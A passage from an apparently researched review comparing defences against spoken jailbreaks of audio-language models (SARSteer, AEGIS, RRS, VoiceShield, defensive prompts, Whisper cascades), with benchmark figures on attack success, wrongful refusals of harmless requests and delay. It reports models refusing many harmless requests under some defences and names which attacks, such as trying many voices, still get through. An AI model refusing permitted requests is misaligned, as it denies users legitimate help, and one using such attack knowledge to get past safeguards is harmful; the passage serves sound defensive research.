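SARSteer therefore takes its refusal signal from writing. The researchers ran 100 spoken harmful requests through the model twice, the second time with a written refusal added to the prompt, such as "I cannot assist with that." Write $a$ for the audio, $t$ for the accompanying text, $p$ for the added refusal and $h^{(\ell)}$ for the activation at the last position in layer $\ell$. The steering vector is the average difference:

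$$v^{(\ell)} = \text{mean}\left[h^{(\ell)}(a,\,t+p)\right] - \text{mean}\left[h^{(\ell)}(a,\,t)\right]$$

Adding this vector alone would make the model refuse harmless requests too. To limit that, the researchers used 100 harmless requests worded much like the harmful ones. For instance, they paired a question about faking a bank statement with one about obtaining an official statement. They found the ten directions along which the activations for the harmless requests varied most, and removed the part of $v$ that lies along them. If the columns of $U$ are those ten directions, the final vector and the change to each activation are

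$$v_\perp^{(\ell)} = (I - UU^\top)\,v^{(\ell)}, \qquad h_{\text{new}}^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell)} + \alpha\, v_\perp^{(\ell)}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and was 0.1 by default. In two dimensions, if harmless requests varied only along the first axis, the vector $(2, 5)$ would become $(0, 5)$, and every activation would move by 0.5 along the second axis.

SARSteer does not change the features that distinguish one harmless request from another, but it still adds the same vector to the activations for every input, including harmless requests.

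On question pairs not used to compute the vector, attack success fell from 51.6% to 10.8% in Qwen2-Audio and from 15.6% to 10.0% in Kimi-Audio. On AJailBench, a separate collection of jailbreaks, it fell from 48.8% to 18.0% in Qwen2-Audio and from 17.0% to 11.0% in Kimi-Audio.

Lin and colleagues measured the cost with a balanced refusal rate, which gives equal weight to refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones:

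$$\text{balanced refusal rate} = \frac{R_{\text{harmful}} + (1 - R_{\text{harmless}})}{2}$$

On the paired questions, SARSteer raised the share of requests refused ($R$) from 70.2% to about 80% in Qwen2-Audio and from 61.4% to 88.8% in Kimi-Audio.

The pairs also revealed an increase in wrongful refusals that AirBench, a general test of audio understanding, mostly missed. With the FigStep defence prompt, Qwen2-Audio refused 90.0% of the harmful questions, up from 62.0%, but it also refused 63.6% of the harmless ones, up from 21.6%. Its balanced rate therefore fell from 70.2% to 63.2%. On AirBench, the same prompt raised refusals only from 1.23% to 2.64%.

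### How AEGIS decides when to intervene

AEGIS, the defence that Liao and colleagues built on the risk-to-refusal gap, tries to leave harmless requests alone by estimating the risk first. A small network $f_\theta$ reads the activation at the last position of the prompt in one middle layer, $\ell_g$, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

$$g = \sigma\left(f_\theta(h_{\ell_g})\right)$$

If the score is below a threshold, the model answers as usual. If it is above, small trained matrices $A_\ell$ and $B_\ell$, called adapters, change the activations in later layers:

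$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha \cdot g \cdot B_\ell(A_\ell(h_\ell))$$

The software increases $\alpha$ step by step until the output meets a preset test for refusal. The model's original weights don't change.

The risk score prevents many refusals of harmless requests. On a spoken version of XSTest, Qwen2-Audio refused 5.3 percentage points more harmless requests with the score in place than it did without a defence. When the researchers left the adapters on for every input, the increase was 21.9 points, with about the same protection against attacks.

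Across six models and three jailbreak collections, AEGIS lowered the average share of unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4% when its training included examples from the collection under test. When the researchers left that collection out of training, the average was 2.6%. The second figure is the better guide for an operator, who will face attacks that nobody has collected yet. Some models did much worse. Voxtral Small, for example, still gave unsafe answers to 10.3% of one left-out collection and 13.2% of another.

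Liao and colleagues describe the increase in over-refusal as marginal. It averaged 6.3 percentage points when training included the tested collection and, by the same calculation, 6.9 when it did not. In the second setting, Voxtral Small's refusal rate for harmless requests quadrupled from 3.2% to 12.8%. Liao and colleagues did not test attackers who know about the defence and try to keep the risk score low.

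### What safety training on audio adds

Safety training on audio gives a model examples of spoken requests it should refuse, which text training lacks. The trained model needs no extra filter, and the training doesn't delay its answers. However, recordings of harmful requests are scarce, and training takes more resources than adding a vector. Such training can greatly improve detection. Qwen2.5-Omni missed all the harmful background sounds before it, while SALMONN-Guard, the resulting guard model, missed about one in twenty. This improvement may not carry over fully to assistants, which have to stay useful as well as recognise harm.

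*Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (2025) presents RRS, a method that tries to train assistants for safety without making them refuse too much. The original Qwen-Audio's representations mixed harmful and harmless questions together. RRS reshapes those representations, while a penalty term limits weight changes that could cause over-refusal or make the model forget other skills.

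Across Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, over-refusal rose by an average of only 0.88%. Without the penalty, all three models refused more harmless requests but were not significantly safer, and Qwen2-Audio's over-refusal rate reached 9.14%.

An operator's later changes can also weaken safety training on audio. Roh and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless recordings can undo refusals, so the bank would need to test the model again after adapting it to its own calls.

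### Seven defences on the same model

Developers usually test their own defence under conditions they chose. Liao and colleagues tested AEGIS and six alternatives on Qwen2-Audio against the same attacks, after retraining the competing methods on AEGIS's data. The alternatives include ALMGuard, which adds a small disturbance to parts of the sound to trigger the model's own refusals, and OmniSteer, the steering method Wang, Li and colleagues developed for conflicts between text, images and sound. The three middle columns of the table give the share of unsafe answers, and AEGIS's figures are for collections left out of its training.

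| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench dialogues | Change in over-refusal, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.55% | 16.70% | 42.45% | – |
| Defensive system prompt | 9.73% | 26.96% | 33.94% | +12.0 |
| ALMGuard | 13.09% | 22.73% | 43.55% | +12.0 |
| RRS | 11.61% | 26.32% | 38.71% | +11.3 |
| OmniSteer | 12.21% | 17.02% | 42.96% | +0.8 |
| SARSteer | 4.43% | 6.13% | 26.91% | +41.6 |
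| Whisper transcription first | 12.15% | 31.09% | 3.17% | +1.4 |
| AEGIS | 0.80% | 0.80% | 0.00% | +5.3 |

SARSteer reduced unsafe answers on all three collections, but it also raised Qwen2-Audio's refusal rate on harmless requests by 41.6 points, from 36.8% to 78.4%. The method's own paper, by contrast, reported balanced refusal rates.

Differences in the harmless examples may explain much of the disagreement. Lin and colleagues used harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones to decide which directions to protect. Liao and colleagues refitted SARSteer with AEGIS's harmless training data, which included many general instructions that may not represent borderline requests. If so, SARSteer needs carefully matched examples, and an operator who lacks them could seriously damage the assistant.

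AEGIS has the best results in the table, but its developers ran the comparison on only one model. RRS and SARSteer did worse when another team tested them, and no outside test of AEGIS appears here.

### Attack success, harmless refusals and delay

The most useful independent comparison covers fewer defences but more models. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, May 2026) tested two defences on ten open models and measured attack success, refusals of harmless requests and delay. The first defence, VoiceShield, is a classifier based on the Whisper speech recogniser. It checks the caller's audio before the model receives it. The second was a defensive system prompt, which had to go in the user's message for the two Voxtral models.

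The researchers used a synthetic voice to read 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench. They also applied five kinds of attack to the harmful ones. Two of these attacks try up to 20 versions of a recording, varying either the voice and language or the sound quality, and count as successful if any version works.

| | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
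| Plain harmful request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Conventional jailbreak read aloud | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Role play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request buried among harmless tasks | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Up to 20 voices and languages | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Up to 20 versions of the sound | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Average of the six rows above | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

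VoiceShield stopped nearly all the conventional jailbreaks but made almost no difference when the attacker could try many voices. The prompt was much more effective overall, but it made the models refuse almost half of the harmless requests, even though it included an instruction to answer harmless questions on sensitive topics.

The figures for individual models contain a few points of noise. VoiceShield blocks the same recordings whichever model it protects. Voxtral Small refused only 14% of harmless requests with the guard in place, so the guard blocked at most 14% of them, yet refusals rose by 17 points in three other models.

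Attack success rate can be misleading by itself. For Audio Flamingo 3, the defensive prompt cut the average attack success rate from 26% to 1%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 6% to 53%.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests like these, 20 of them harmful and 980 harmless. Adding the prompt reduces harmful answers from about 5 to almost none, but raises wrongful refusals from 59 to 519, or about 92 more for each harmful answer prevented. A bank would probably turn away fewer callers, because most calls to a bank are much less provocative than JailbreakBench's harmless requests, but the ratio shows why the second measure is essential when harmful requests are rare.

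The same prompt offered a much better trade-off in another model, MiDashengLM. The attack success rate fell from 32.0% to 10.7%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 5% to 14%. In the same 1,000 requests, the prompt would prevent about 4 harmful answers and cause 88 more refusals of harmless requests.

A model can refuse many harmless requests even without an added defence. MOSS-Audio-4B had the lowest attack success rate of the ten models, 5.3%, but refused 56% of harmless requests.

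Delay matters on a phone call, where a one-second pause is noticeable. VoiceShield's check took 0.136 seconds. For requests that all ten models refused, VoiceShield reduced the average total time from 2.79 to 1.96 seconds, because it blocked many of them before the model started. For requests that all ten answered, the average rose from 6.35 to 6.57 seconds. These totals include the time the researchers' judge took to score each answer, which callers would not have to wait for.

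The average response time fell to 4.45 seconds with the defensive prompt, but this average covers only the two requests that all ten models still answered, compared with 23 without a defence. The models also gave shorter answers. Feng and colleagues rightly warn against treating a shorter delay as greater efficiency, since a refusal takes less time than a useful answer.

AEGIS might slow down responses to risky requests because it may need several adjustments before the model refuses. Liao and colleagues don't report how long these adjustments take.

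### Turning speech back into text

A cascade avoids most of the problem of transferring safety training to speech, but how much this helps depends on how much less safely the model behaves in speech than in text. It might help Gemini-3-Pro protect credentials, which that model does far better in text. Kimi-Audio and Qwen3-Omni already refuse plain harmful requests in speech, so a cascade would add little there.

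The closest test of a cascade as a defence is the Whisper row in Liao and colleagues' comparison on Qwen2-Audio. They say only that the audio was transcribed beforehand, and they still used an audio-language model after that step, so the test only roughly approximates a real cascade. Transcription cut unsafe answers to the dialogues from 42.45% to 3.17% and raised over-refusal by only 1.4 points. But on the JALMBench attacks, which include accented and foreign-language speech, unsafe answers nearly doubled, from 16.70% to 31.09%. The model may have given some of its earlier safe answers only because it misheard the requests, which Whisper then helped it understand.

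The speech recogniser can fail too. Feng and colleagues cite research on sounds designed to control Whisper's output. If a transcript leaves out the harmful part, a text safeguard can't detect it.

Even a perfect transcript leaves out every cue from the voice and the room, so the text model in a cascade would receive all of SACRED-Bench's recordings with harmful background sounds as ordinary speech. If the bank's transcript had no speaker labels, a second person's words could also appear to be the customer's.

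Designers of end-to-end models face a milder version of this choice. Some models convert sound into a limited set of audio tokens, and others keep it as continuous vectors. Luo and colleagues point out that tokens can lose cues that matter for safety, while continuous vectors preserve more of the voice but give attackers more to manipulate.

An operator could keep the cascade and restore some of the lost information in writing. Separate detectors would check the audio for a second speaker or signs of distress and add a note to the transcript, such as "another person is speaking quietly near the caller". This might help any model with a speech grounding gap, meaning one that can identify a cue in the sound when asked but acts on it correctly only when the cue is written. AudioGuard already combines a transcript with sound detectors, but it uses them to allow or block a recording rather than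 to inform the assistant. Mistaken notes would also cause new over-refusals. If a detector mistook a television for a second person, the bank's assistant would refuse to read out a balance to a customer who was alone.
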